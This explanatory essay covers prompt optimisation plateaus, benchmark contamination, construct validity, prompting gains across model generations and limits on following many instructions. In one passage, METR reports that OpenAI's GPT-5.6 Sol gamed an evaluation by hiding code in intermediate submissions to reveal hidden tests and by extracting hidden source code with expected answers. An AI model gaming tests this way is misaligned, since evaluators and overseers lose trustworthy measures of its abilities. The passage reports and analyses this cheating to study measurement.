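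The customised prompt raised the share of predictions within one point from 67% to 69% on GPT-4.1. It told the model to put any explicit verdict first, to weigh the good points against the bad, and not to mark a fan down too far for one minor complaint. With the same prompt, the share was 67% on the newer GPT-5.2 and 61% on the smaller GPT-4.1 mini.

One fan wrote that the game was exciting but an encounter with a vendor was very unpleasant. The fan gave the day an 8, and the model predicted a 4. We can't tell from the comment how much the encounter affected the fan's rating, and no prompt can supply that information. Hong and colleagues report that accuracy depended far more on the type of comment than on the prompt or the model. Predictions came within a point of the fan's rating for 86% of comments with only positive keywords and 44% of those with only negative ones.

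The vendor example is convincing, but the paper doesn't show how many of the remaining errors are of that kind. The best configuration's predictions were 0.83 points too low on average, and 86% of its large errors were underestimates. By the paper's counts, adding one point to every prediction below 10 would raise exact matches from 39% to about 43% and predictions within one point from 69% to at least 71%. This correction uses no extra information about any fan, yet it gains about as much as the customised prompt did. So 69% isn't the limit of what can be predicted from the comments, and a prompt that corrected the bias more strongly might do better.

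The headline measure is also insensitive. About 65% of the fans gave a rating of 8, 9 or 10, so a program that ignored the comments and always answered 9 would come within one point 65% of the time. Its average error would be 1.96 points, compared with 1.22 for the best configuration. The within-one-point score therefore barely reflects how much the model got from the comments, and a two-point change in that score is a poor guide to how much prompts can add.

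Hong and colleagues acknowledge that they studied one kind of survey and didn't try worked examples or step-by-step reasoning. Both of their prompts also made the model give its rating before its explanation, so the explanation couldn't improve the rating. They predict that other designs won't raise the ceiling, and call this prediction testable. The general principle about missing facts holds for any dataset, but the 69% figure comes from two prompts, three models from one developer and one sport, and is uncertain even for those.

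A direct test would be to ask human readers to guess the ratings from the same comments. If careful readers also came within a point about 69% of the time, the case that the comments lack the necessary information would be much stronger.

### Sorting the company's 160 failures

The company can run this kind of test on its own plateau. Suppose two experienced clerks read the 160 letters that the best prompt got wrong, without seeing the key or the model's answers. They find that the key is wrong for 25 letters, and the model had chosen the right category for 18 of these. Another 30 letters, with requests like "Please call me about my policy", don't contain enough information to choose a category. The other 105 have a correct key and enough information.

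Correcting the answer keys raises the score from 68% to 71.6%. Because 30 letters are vague, no prompt can score above about 94% except by lucky guesses. The plateau is far below that, so the benchmark explains only part of it. The failures on the 105 clear letters come from the model or the prompt search.

To tell which, the staff can group the 105 letters by the rule they need. Some may need the rule that a neighbour's burst pipe is a liability claim. The staff can add that rule to the prompt and test it on other letters that need it. If the model now sorts them correctly, it already had the ability and the prompt search had missed the rule. If it still fails when given the rule, worked examples and room to reason, that is fair evidence that it can't do this part of the job.

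The rules for different groups may interfere with each other in one prompt, so the company can't assume the gains from each group will add up. The company also needs new letters to test the final prompt, since its staff have already read these.

Development scores don't help judge the search. In one hearsay run from *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, the development score rose from 76% to 96%, while the test score rose by only one question.

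### Scores that are higher than the ability

Scores can also level off above a model's actual ability. A common reason is contamination, the presence of a benchmark's questions or answers in the model's training data. The model can then recall an answer instead of working it out.

OpenAI looked for contamination in SWE-bench Verified by having GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. GPT-5 had each task's description and the programmer's original fix. Over 15 turns, it varied the system prompt, the question and the opening words of the model's reply, trying to draw out details that the model could only have remembered. For some tasks, all three models reproduced the original fix or specific wording from the task description. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment from the code word for word. GPT-5 could have given away some answers, so OpenAI had another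 model check the strongest cases for this and then reviewed them by hand.

This was a search for prompts that trigger recall. An ordinary prompt optimiser selects prompts only by score, so it would favour one that triggers recall just as much as one that improves the model's reasoning. The risk is smaller for the insurance company, because its letters are private and probably not in any model's training data.

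Evaluators can avoid much of the problem by using questions that nobody had answered when the model's training data ended. *Announcing FrontierMath Erdos* describes how Epoch AI plans to do this with 68 mathematics problems that had no known solution as of August 2026. As people or models solve them, the solutions will end up in training data. For each later comparison, Epoch AI can drop the problems solved before any of the models' training cutoffs and score all the models on the rest. Keeping questions secret gives less protection, because other people may have access to them. Epoch AI discloses that OpenAI paid for the development of the original FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it.

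A model can also exploit the test while taking it. METR (2026) found this when it tried to measure the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. This measure is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In some tasks, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in Sol than in any other public model it had run in the same test software.

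The result depended almost entirely on how METR counted these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | over 270 hours | none given |

METR usually counts cheating as failure, which probably underestimates what Sol can do, since a model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it honestly. Counting it as success credits the model for the wrong skill. Leaving out the attempts that involved cheating removed all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most, and the upper end of the interval became more than five years of full-time work. METR doesn't regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. It concluded from the long-term trend and other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied, that Sol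 wasn't far beyond the best existing models.

METR believes that the prompts in its test software and the exact wording of the tasks can affect how often a model cheats. A new prompt could therefore change the measured time horizon by many hours without changing how well the model programs. An optimiser working on such a test might find prompts that encourage cheating, because those prompts score better. An evaluator should read some of the answers that scored well before trusting a gain from a new prompt.

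### What the test measures

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability that people take it to measure. The term comes from psychology, where it applies to traits such as intelligence and anxiety that nobody can observe directly. The company's test measures agreement with past filing decisions, but the skill the company wants is getting each letter to the department that can deal with it. The two may differ if the clerks habitually misfiled letters.

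*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) applies the concept to machine learning. It explains that researchers now justify a new method largely by showing that it beats the best previous score on a relevant benchmark. If the benchmark doesn't measure what it is meant to, that justification fails even when the score is accurate.

OpenAI's audits give a clear case of a limit in the benchmark. The tasks came from code changes that people had discussed, often at length, and programmers had written the tests to check one particular change. The benchmark therefore partly measured whether a model could guess or remember a programmer's unstated choices. OpenAI now recommends that experienced developers write new tasks specifically for testing models. The chess study raises the same question about prompts, since the models that got better at puzzles didn't play significantly better moves in short games.

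Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, thinks benchmarks are fundamentally broken but not beyond repair, according to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026). He calls them "the mistake that made machine learning." In 2012, for instance, a neural network beat its rivals on ImageNet, an image classification benchmark, and that result set off the rapid growth of modern AI.

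The abstract of Hardt's *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) lists the standard complaints about benchmarks. Fixed tests narrow researchers' aims and invite gaming, developers build models that exploit quirks in the data, good scores often don't carry over to real use, and comparisons between machines and humans are especially misleading. But Hardt argues that benchmarks have still driven progress, and he tries to explain how. According to Agenda Bookshop's page for the book, his answer is that benchmarks contribute to science mainly by ranking models, and that evaluating a single model is secondary.

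Work from his group on unreliable labels helps to explain why a benchmark can rank models correctly even when some of its answers are wrong. *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, reports that when annotators make mistakes, it is best to collect one label per question and label more questions. Suppose a team can afford 1,500 yes/no labels, each with a 10% chance of being wrong, and wants to compare two models with true accuracies of 80% and 75%. If it labels 1,500 questions once, the models will score about 74% and 70%, a gap of 4 points. If it labels 500 questions three times and takes the majority, only 2.8% of the answers will be wrong, and the gap will be about 4.7 points. But with a third as many questions, chance variation in the gap is about 1.7 times as large. Labelling 1,500 questions once therefore identifies the better model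 more reliably, even though a perfect model would score only about 90%.

The corrected FrontierMath results fit this view, because fixing errors in 42% of the problems changed the models' scores much more than their ranking. The argument assumes that the errors don't favour either model. Contamination breaks that assumption, since a model that has seen more of the answers will rank higher than it should.

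The company can use a test set with some wrong labels to choose between two prompts for the same model, as long as neither prompt has been fitted to the clerks' errors. That choice also depends only on how the prompts rank. But wrong labels directly change the scores, so they affect any claim that prompting stops at 68%.

The obvious remedy for a saturated benchmark is a harder one, and researchers have proposed dynamic benchmarks, which keep adding questions that current models get wrong. Hardt's group proved that progress on such benchmarks can stall after a few rounds. If the insurance company kept adding the letters that its latest prompt had failed on, its scores could reach another plateau, and it would have to look for the cause again.

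## Do better models gain less from prompting?

A plateau applies to one model, and developers release new models every few months. Suppose the insurance company switches to its model's successor. On the 500 test letters, the plain prompt now scores 74%, and the prompt that scored 68% on the old model scores 75%. Its gain over the plain prompt has fallen from six points to one, so a manager might conclude that prompt engineering is no longer worth the trouble.

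The smaller gain has at least three possible explanations. The new model may do on its own what the old prompt asked for, such as reasoning before it answers. It may already score close to the test's maximum. Or it may benefit from different prompts that nobody has looked for yet. An old prompt can therefore stop helping even when the best possible prompt would still raise the score substantially.

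### One strict prompt on three OpenAI models

*You Don't Need Prompt Engineering Anymore* (Khan, 2025) tested three prompts with GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o and GPT-5 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The first was the question alone, and the second asked the model to think step by step. The third was a strict prompt that called the model "a pure mathematical reasoning engine" and told it to use only the numbers and relationships in the problem, avoid outside common sense, show every step, and write "Final Answer:" before its result.

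| Model | Problems | Bare question | Step by step | Strict rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 100 | 86% | 91% | 93% |
| GPT-4o | 100 | 88% | 93% | 97% |
| GPT-5 | 100 | 97% | 99% | 97% |
| GPT-5 | 1,317 | 94.0% | 96.4% | 94.0% |

Khan calls this pattern a "prompting inversion" and suggests that the rules stopped GPT-4o from misapplying common sense but made GPT-5 read questions too literally. In one problem, a host needs 0.75 gift bags per invited guest because a quarter of guests won't come. With the step-by-step prompt, GPT-4o adjusted for the absent guests twice, and the strict rules prevented this. In another, a lemonade stand sells 15 cups at $2 each on Monday and 20 cups "at the same price" on Tuesday. Under the strict rules, GPT-5 answered that it couldn't determine the total, because "the same price" might mean the same total for the day.

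The evidence that the rules helped GPT-4o is weak. In a single run, it solved four more problems out of 100 with the rules than with the step-by-step prompt. Even if the rules had fixed four answers and made no others wrong, a result that lopsided would arise by chance about one time in eight. One of the four is also doubtful. The question asks for the next number after 2, 3, 5, 8 and 12. The gaps are 1, 2, 3 and 4, so the next number should be 17, which is what GPT-4o answered with the step-by-step prompt. The answer key has 18, which follows from a rule stated in the question that the listed numbers don't obey.

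The evidence on GPT-5 is stronger. On the full benchmark, it made 79 errors with the strict rules and 48 with the step-by-step prompt. Chance alone would produce a gap that large less than 1% of the time. But GPT-5 also made 79 errors with the bare question, so the strict prompt did no harm compared with no prompt, though it didn't reduce errors even though it also asked for step-by-step work. The explanation about literal reading rests on three errors in the 100-problem sample, and GPT-5 also made three errors on that sample with the bare question, which contained no rules. Removing only the ban on common sense would be a better test, but Khan leaves such experiments to future work.

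Marking may also have affected the comparison. The program that marked the answers looked first for "Final Answer:", then for a boxed result, and otherwise took the last number in the response, so it would record "160 minutes (2 hours and 40 minutes)" as 40. Only the strict prompt asked for "Final Answer:", so the program may have marked some correct answers to the bare question wrong, although Khan reports that it read over 99% of answers successfully. It is also unclear which model produced the GPT-5 results, because the paper lists a preview version dated October 2024, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025.

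### Counting gains in points or in errors

The step-by-step prompt removed about the same share of errors on all three models: 36% of GPT-4o mini's, 42% of GPT-4o's and 39% of GPT-5's. It added five points on GPT-4o and only 2.4 on GPT-5, but GPT-4o had twelve points left to gain and GPT-5 had six. The figures for the two older models are rough because each rests on a net gain of five problems. Still, the results are consistent with the prompt working as well as before on a model that makes fewer mistakes.

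The choice of measure can reverse a conclusion. *PRIME* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven open models on a chessboard puzzle. The boards had 4 to 12 squares on each side, with all but one of the queens in place. The model had to name the column for the last queen so that no two queens attacked each other. The models averaged 37.4% with a plain prompt and 90.0% with one about three times as long. The longer prompt listed the rules, told the model to check each column, specified the answer format and gave worked examples.

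| Model | Plain prompt | Long prompt | Points gained | Relative gain | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 24.3% | 83.8% | 59.5 | 245% | 79% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 57.8% | 96.4% | 38.6 | 67% | 91% |

Xu and colleagues emphasise the relative gain and conclude that small models benefit most from better prompts. But a model that starts at 57.8% can't gain more than 73% in relative terms, however good the prompt. The larger model got close to that maximum and removed a larger share of its errors. Across the seven models, the share of errors removed also tended to rise with size. When the researchers deleted the column check from the long prompt, the smallest model lost 24.9 points and the largest 8.1, but errors rose to about 2.5 times their previous number in the smallest model and more than three times in the largest.

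The model can solve the puzzle without checking the diagonals. The seven queens already in place occupy seven of the board's eight columns, so the last queen must go in the empty one. One sentence pointing this out might work as well as the long prompt. The paper's error analysis attributes 80% of errors to diagonal conflicts and 13% to column conflicts, which is hard to reconcile with the task because every wrong column on these boards already contains a queen.

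These results show that a plain prompt can leave much of a model's ability unused, but the models differ mainly in size, so the results don't show how the effect of prompting changes from one generation to the next. The paper's headline result, a rise from 26.8% to 93.8% across 86 algorithmic tasks, doesn't measure prompting alone, because the system also uses fine-tuning, a second agent to check each step, and voting among several attempts.

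### Coding tasks and three pairs of models

Scores close to 100% make it difficult to tell whether a prompt has stopped working. *Aging of Prompt Engineering Techniques Across LLM Versions* (Rudyk, Oertel and Hebig, 2026) uses a test on which every model solved fewer than half the tasks. The researchers asked six models to write Python functions taken from real projects and ran each function against tests. The models were three pairs of older and newer versions, though all six date from 2024 or earlier. Each model attempted every task three times with each of five prompts. The researchers removed tasks with faulty output, leaving 195.

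The plain prompt gave only the task and asked for one block of code. Each of the others added two examples, a request to reason step by step, a request to express that reasoning in code, or a mix of correct and deliberately wrong worked examples. The table, calculated from the paper's counts, shows how many more or fewer tasks were solved with each prompt than with the plain one, averaged over the three runs.

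| Model | Plain prompt (of 195) | Two examples | Step by step | Reasoning in code | Right and wrong examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 81.7 | +8.3 | −1.0 | −6.0 | +6.7 |
| GPT-4o | 82.7 | +2.3 | −1.7 | −2.7 | +7.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 67.7 | +7.3 | +6.7 | +5.3 | +4.3 |
| Mistral-Large | 79.3 | +9.3 | −3.0 | −3.3 | +9.7 |
| Qwen2 7B | 72.0 | −4.0 | −2.3 | +0.3 | −3.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 72.7 | +1.7 | −1.0 | −1.3 | +4.7 |

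Rudyk and colleagues conclude that newer GPT models gain less from prompting techniques, while Qwen models "continue to benefit substantially" from examples. The counts support only part of this. Plain examples were less useful to GPT-4o than to GPT-3.5, but the mixture of right and wrong examples was slightly more useful. Step-by-step reasoning didn't help either GPT model, so there was no benefit to lose. Qwen2 did worse with both kinds of examples, so its successor's gains are new, and the gain from plain examples is less than two tasks out of 195.

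Even the clearest case of a prompting technique helping a newer model less is uncertain. The gain from two examples fell from 4.3 percentage points on GPT-3.5 to about 1.2 on GPT-4o, a drop of 3.1 points. But an earlier study by Khojah and colleagues, which Rudyk and colleagues partly replicated, also tested GPT-4o with and without the two examples. On the same 195 tasks, the examples added 3.9 points in that study and 1.3 in the replication. This 2.6-point difference, for the same technique on the same model, is almost as large as the drop between the two models. GPT-4o also solved only one more task than GPT-3.5 with the plain prompt, so the smaller gain can hardly come from the newer model being much better at this test.

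The scores may have less room to rise than they seem to. GPT-4o solved 43.4% of tasks in one attempt and 44.5% when the best of three counted, so it either solved a task almost every time or almost never. Many functions in this kind of benchmark use code from elsewhere in their project, but the prompts only described the function. Khojah and colleagues found that adding the function's signature, which includes its arguments, was one of the two most reliable ways to improve results. Rudyk and colleagues left that technique out, so missing information may account for many of the failures.

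### When a model reasons without being asked

Some models now use by default a technique that users once had to prompt for. Microsoft researchers developed Medprompt to help GPT-4 answer medical exam questions. It gave the model similar questions with solutions, had it reason step by step, and took a majority vote over several runs with the answer options shuffled each time. On MedQA, a set of 1,273 questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam, GPT-4 Turbo scored 81.4% with five fixed examples and 90.2% with Medprompt.

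*From Medprompt to o1* (Nori, Usuyama and colleagues, 2024) then tested o1-preview, which OpenAI had trained to reason before answering. It scored 96.0% on MedQA with only a simple prompt. To check whether it had memorised the questions, the researchers also tested it on 275 questions from a Japanese exam held after its training data ended. It scored 98.2%, compared with 92.7% for GPT-4 Turbo with Medprompt. The older model with Medprompt still scored higher on one of the smaller tests, which covered clinical knowledge (95.8% to 93.6%).

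They also tried the parts of Medprompt on o1-preview. Giving it five examples lowered its MedQA score, while describing the task in more detail helped slightly. Majority voting helped on every benchmark. The model no longer needed to be asked to reason step by step, but asking it to reason for longer made it produce more reasoning tokens, and its accuracy tended to rise with them.

This is better evidence that a model has absorbed a technique than a smaller gain would be, because Nori and colleagues could count the reasoning tokens, which o1-preview produced even when the prompt asked for only the final answer. *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* (2026) gives a similar example from mathematics, where the specialised model Mathstral wrote out a complete solution when given only the problem. The paper suggests that explicit instructions to reason step by step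 may interfere with such models. Built-in reasoning would also explain why o3 Mini gained so little from better prompts in the Stanford study of HELM scores.

But MedQA scores also had little room left to rise. Nori and colleagues suspect that 96% is close to the highest score possible, given the benchmark's flawed questions. They put the cost of answering all 1,273 questions at about $5 for a score of 88% (GPT-4o with examples), $50 for 92% (GPT-4o with Medprompt) and $500 for 96% (o1-preview with five votes). At those prices, improving a cheap model with a better prompt can be worth more than switching to a better model.

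### Do large models need shorter answers?

Larger models sometimes gain more from a prompt than smaller ones. In *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models*, Hakim (2026) ran 31 models on 1,485 problems from five benchmarks, using the same neutral prompts for every model. On 115 problems (7.7%), the small models outscored the large ones by an average of 28.4 percentage points. Hakim attributes this to large models writing too much and introducing errors as they do.

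To test the idea, Hakim gave seven of the models the 115 problems again with an instruction to be brief, such as a limit of 50 words for mathematics. The four larger models' scores rose from 40.2% to 66.5%, while the three small models' scores fell by 3.1 points from 84.4%. When the prompt allowed only the final answer, the larger models scored 61.7%, so some written reasoning helped. On the mathematics and science problems, the larger models overtook the small ones.

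Hakim had selected these problems because large models did badly on them, and some of those failures would probably have disappeared with any change of prompt. The larger models in the second test were also unusually prone to the problem, so the paper treats its estimate of the effect as an upper bound. If the instruction to be brief made no difference on the other 1,370 problems, a gain of 26 points on these 115 (7.7% of the benchmark) would raise the overall score by about two points. Hakim did not test the instruction on the other problems, where it could have lowered scores.

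The brief prompts also changed the format of the answer on the 68 of the 115 problems that were multiple choice. The neutral prompt for these contained only the question and the word "Answer:", while the brief one asked for the letter of the option and one sentence of explanation. The marking program counted an answer as wrong if it couldn't find a letter, so some of the improvement may have come from clearer formatting. The reading benchmark BoolQ was the only one whose neutral prompt already specified the form of the answer ("Yes" or "No"), and the only one where the gap between small and large models didn't shrink. But formatting can't be the whole explanation, because the larger models also overtook the small ones on the 13 mathematics problems, where neither prompt specified the form of the answer.

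### How to tell the explanations apart

To show that a new model has absorbed a technique, researchers need to look at what it writes when the prompt doesn't ask for that technique. Nori and colleagues did this by counting reasoning tokens. Rudyk and colleagues scored only the finished code, so we can't tell from their results whether GPT-4o had started to do without examples what earlier models learned from them. To rule out the possibility that scores had little room to rise, researchers also need a test on which the model still gets many questions wrong. GSM8K and MedQA no longer meet that condition for the strongest models in these studies.

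Researchers have to search for prompts again on each model to find out whether the useful ones have changed. Reusing the same few prompts across model generations can't show this, even when the test leaves plenty of room for improvement. The chess study by Lesort and colleagues searched separately on each model, using puzzles that left such room. The gains showed no clear link with the starting score, since the weakest model and one of the two strongest gained essentially nothing, while the third strongest gained the most. This is evidence against a simple rule that better models gain less, though only for prompts that don't ask for written reasoning.

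There is less evidence for longer tasks. *Let's Have a Conversation* (2026) compared agents that help a decision-maker, played by another model, solve an optimisation problem through conversation. It ran the strongest and weakest of four designs on three generations of GPT models, including GPT-5. The weakest design improved with newer models because these models explored possible solutions more effectively. The strongest design stayed ahead, but by a smaller margin. The designs differed in their tools as well as their prompts, so the remaining lead doesn't measure the effect of prompting alone. The paper suggests that adapting the prompts and tools to the newer models could bring further gains, in which case the smaller margin understates what careful design can add.

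The insurance company can check all three explanations for why its old prompt's gain fell from six points to one. If it reads fifty answers to the plain prompt and finds that the new model already applies the rule about burst pipes, the old prompt has become partly redundant. The plain prompt scores 74%, and only the vague letters, about 6% of the total, are beyond any prompt except by luck, so lack of room isn't the reason. The staff would also need to search again on the new model, and if several different searches add nothing on fresh letters, the manager has a good case for stopping. The one point that the old prompt still adds is well within the margin of error, so they can conclude very little from it.

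## Can benchmarks find the limits of custom instructions?

The insurance company's sorting prompt has one job, and the staff can judge every change to it by the share of letters it sorts correctly. Custom instructions are harder to judge. Suppose one of the company's claims handlers uses a chatbot for all her work, from replies to customers to questions about what a policy covers. She has saved five rules in its settings:

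- Give the answer in the first sentence.
- Keep every reply under 150 words.
- Explain any legal term.
- Name the policy clause behind any statement about cover.
- Don't apologise on the company's behalf.

These rules apply to every request, including ones she didn't have in mind when she wrote them. A limit of 150 words suits an email to a customer but not a summary of a forty-page loss report. The rules can also conflict with what she types. If she asks for a full explanation, the model has to choose between that request and her word limit. Most of the rules concern style or format, so an answer can break them and still be correct.

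Benchmarks can show how many such rules a model can follow and whether the rules change how often its answers are right, but finding out whether the rules are useful to her requires testing them on her own requests.

### How a program checks the rules

IFEval, the best-known benchmark of this kind, has 541 prompts and 25 types of rules that a program can verify, according to *Replay Failures as Successes* (2025). A rule might set a word count or require a keyword. IFBench is newer and harder, with 58 types. *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following* (2026) describes two scores that researchers can report on each benchmark. The instruction-level score is the share of all rules that the model obeyed, and the prompt-level score is the share of prompts for which it obeyed every rule.

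The gap between the two scores grows as rules accumulate. In *When Instructions Multiply*, Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues measured how often GPT-4o obeyed single rules. It always included a title, avoided forbidden words 95% of the time, wrote the right number of paragraphs 87% of the time and wrote the right number of sentences 73% of the time. If combining the last three rules made none of them harder, and the failures were independent, GPT-4o would obey all three in about 60% of answers (0.95 × 0.87 × 0.73).

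A good score on one set of rules may not carry over to others. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (2025), which introduced IFBench, found that most models overfit to a small set of rules and did worse on unfamiliar ones. It also acknowledges that many of the rules people really use are hard to verify, and that its own rules can seem contrived. A program can count the words in the claims handler's replies and search them for "sorry", but it can't easily tell whether the first sentence answers the question or whether the reply names the right clause.

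### From 10 rules to 500

IFScale, a benchmark introduced in *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?* (Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues, 2025), measures how compliance falls as rules are added. The model writes a business report, and each rule requires it to include one exact word, such as "accountability". The number of rules rises from 10 to 500 in steps of 10, and each of 20 models wrote five reports at every step. The table shows the average share of required words that appeared.

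| Model | 10 rules | 50 | 100 | 250 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 99.6% | 98.4% | 84.8% | 68.9% |
| o3 (high effort) | 100% | 99.6% | 98.2% | 97.8% | 62.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100% | 99.6% | 94.8% | 72.9% | 52.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 98.0% | 98.8% | 95.4% | 74.0% | 48.9% |
| GPT-4o | 94.0% | 82.8% | 49.0% | 22.2% | 15.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 98.0% | 78.0% | 43.4% | 16.6% | 8.5% |

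Jaroslawicz and colleagues describe three ways accuracy falls as the number of rules grows. Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 stay nearly perfect up to a threshold of 150 rules or more and then decline. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet decline steadily. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku drop early, and the weakest models level off at 7 to 15%. The paper calls this third pattern exponential decay.

That last curve is roughly flat if we count words instead of percentages. Claude 3.5 Haiku included about 40 of the required words whether the list had 50, 100, 250 or 500. It also took about 11 seconds each time, so its reports were probably about the same length. The apparent limit on following instructions may therefore be partly due to the length of report the model writes by default. A different prompt might change that length, but IFScale used one prompt for all models.

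Responses also took longer as the number of rules grew, with o3's average time rising from 26 seconds at 10 rules to 220 seconds at 250. Models tended to follow rules near the top of the list more reliably. This bias was strongest at 150 to 200 rules and almost absent at 10, so a user with five rules gains little by ordering them carefully.

### Five thousand words and seven rules

IFScale became too easy within a year. Arize, a company that sells monitoring tools for AI software, reran the test on 2026 models in *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions* and found that some scored 100% with 500 rules. It had to extend the list of required words to 10,000 to find where they failed. DeepSeek V4 Pro began to drop words at around 750 and missed nearly half by 2,000. Claude Opus 4.7 included about half at 5,000. GPT-5.5 stayed at 99% up to 5,000, apart from one dip.

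Near their limits, the models failed for reasons mostly unrelated to forgetting. A safety filter blocked Claude when the word list contained combinations such as "anthrax" and "cyanide". Gemini 3.1 Pro sometimes used its whole output allowance on reasoning and wrote little or no report. GPT-5.5 sometimes stopped and replied, reasonably, that the request was impractical. Arize made only 92 calls to GPT-5.5 and hasn't published a formal paper. It infers that people can now put thousands of detailed instructions in one file, but concedes that the test only checks whether models include the listed words.

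A stricter test of the same model gives a much lower figure. Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, wrote prompts that combined 1 to 12 rules, drawn from 36 types that a program could check. One prompt asks for an essay about renewable energy that has exactly three paragraphs, avoids the letter "e", uses no word longer than eight letters, and includes "solar", "carbon" and "wind". GPT-5.5 did best of the 15 models, but when given seven rules, it followed all seven less than half the time. Twelve of the models fell below half with three rules or fewer.

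The two results don't contradict each other. Including a given word is easy, while keeping track of every sentence's length is hard. Vasileva also required every rule to hold. By that standard, a report that included 99% of 5,000 required words would fail for missing about 50. The number of instructions a model can follow therefore depends on the kind of instruction and on how many failures the user will accept.

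Vasileva finds that the failures of different rules are nearly independent, so small chances of failure compound. On average, models given eight rules followed any one of them 41% of the time and all eight in 5.7% of answers. Raising 41% to the eighth power gives less than 0.1%, so most of the perfect answers must have come from a few strong models or easy combinations. Marking may also explain some of the weaker results. Gemini 3.1 Pro put its answer between the requested tags only 47% of the time, and when the tags were missing, the program marked the whole response, which could include stray reasoning.

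Better prompting helped little. Asking the models to plan first didn't change the point at which they fell below half, and letting them correct themselves or taking the best of five attempts moved it by only one or two rules. These results suggest that shortening the list of rules is more likely to help than rewording it, though three techniques are too few to establish a limit on what prompting can do.

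### Where the rules go and whether they conflict

Custom instructions usually sit in the system prompt, the part of the input that comes before the user's message. Eliav (2026), in *Prompt Design at Scale*, tested whether this position matters by having five models write short essays under 10 to 160 rules, placed either in the system prompt or in the user's message. Claude Sonnet 5 obeyed every rule in 94% of essays with 10 rules, 75% with 20, 24% with 40 and none with 80. The other four models were also at or near zero by 80 rules.

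At 160 rules, moving them to the user's message raised the share obeyed by 6.6 points for Claude Haiku, lowered it by 8.7 points for Gemini Flash, and made no clear difference for Claude Sonnet 5. Headings and bullets gave no reliable advantage, though at 40 rules Gemini Flash did 18 points worse when the rules were written as continuous prose instead of plain text. Advice about where to put instructions or how to format them may therefore not carry over from one model to another.

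Instructions can also conflict. In Eliav's test, a model had to include and avoid many words while staying within a word-count range. In *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale*, Elder, Duesterwald and Muthusamy (2025) attribute an important part of the usual decline in compliance as instructions are added to such conflicts. Their method, which repairs the answer after the model has written it, raised compliance by up to 7 points with two instructions and up to 4 with ten. They also built a tool that scores how much a set of instructions conflicts, which would be more informative to a developer than the number of instructions.

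### Personas and correct answers

One of the most common custom instructions gives the model a role, such as "You are a lawyer". In *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful*, Zheng, Pei and colleagues (2023) tested 162 roles on nine open models from four families, using 2,410 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a benchmark that covers subjects from law to mathematics. No role led to significantly better scores than using no role, and some led to worse ones. Roles that matched the question's subject did slightly better than other roles.

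Choosing the best role for each question after seeing the results raised accuracy a lot. Some of that gain must be luck, since a model that guessed at random among four options would almost certainly be right under at least one of 162 roles. When Zheng and colleagues tried to predict the best role in advance, their methods often did no better than picking a role at random.

*Principled Personas* (2025) is a little more favourable. It found that expert roles often improved performance or made no difference, and occasionally reduced it. Irrelevant details, such as a name or favourite colour, frequently lowered performance, even in the largest models.

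Personas can still change a model's answers. Luz de Araujo and Roth (2024), in *Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?*, gave 162 personas to seven models and compared their effects with those of 30 paraphrases of "a helpful assistant". The personas changed the answers more than the paraphrases did on every dataset, including questions about beliefs and values. Benchmarks of factual questions show only that these changes seldom make answers more correct, so a persona may still give a user the tone of a patient teacher.

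### Instruction files for coding agents

Programmers who use coding agents, which are models that can edit files and run commands, often keep a file of standing instructions in each project. AGENTS.md is a common name for it, and more than 60,000 public projects have one. It typically describes the project's layout, tools and conventions.

Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, tested whether these files help agents fix bugs and add features. The four agents were OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.2, Codex with the smaller GPT-5.1 Mini, Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5, and Qwen Code with Qwen3-30B-Coder. Each agent attempted 300 tasks from SWE-bench Lite, both without a file and with one written by a model. Each also attempted 138 tasks from CTXbench, a new set from 12 less familiar projects whose developers had written their own files. An agent succeeded if its code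 passed the tests.

| Instruction file | Tasks | Change in success rate | p-value | Change in cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by a model | SWE-bench Lite | −0.5% | 0.87 | +20% |
| Written by a model | CTXbench | −2% | 0.37 | +23% |
| Written by developers | CTXbench | +2.4% | 0.21 | about +19% |

The model-written files lowered the success rate in five of eight comparisons. The developers' files helped every agent except Claude Code, but the average gain of 2.4% (p = 0.21) could be chance. That p-value implies a margin of error of nearly 4% either way, so a true gain of 6%, which would be useful, is also possible.

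The files failed even though the agents followed them. When a file mentioned the software tool uv, agents used uv 1.6 times per task, compared with less than once in a hundred tasks when the file didn't mention it. They also ran more tests and read more files, which explains the extra cost. But the descriptions of the project's layout didn't help them find the relevant files sooner. Gloaguen and colleagues recommend leaving out model-written files for now and limiting human-written ones to what an agent couldn't find elsewhere.

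The researchers acknowledge that they measured only whether agents solved the task, and only in Python. That measure leaves out much of what developers write instruction files for. If a file asks for a particular coding style, for example, an agent that ignores the request can still pass the tests. The researchers also had a model rewrite each CTXbench task as a detailed specification, which may have supplied information the instruction file would otherwise have added.

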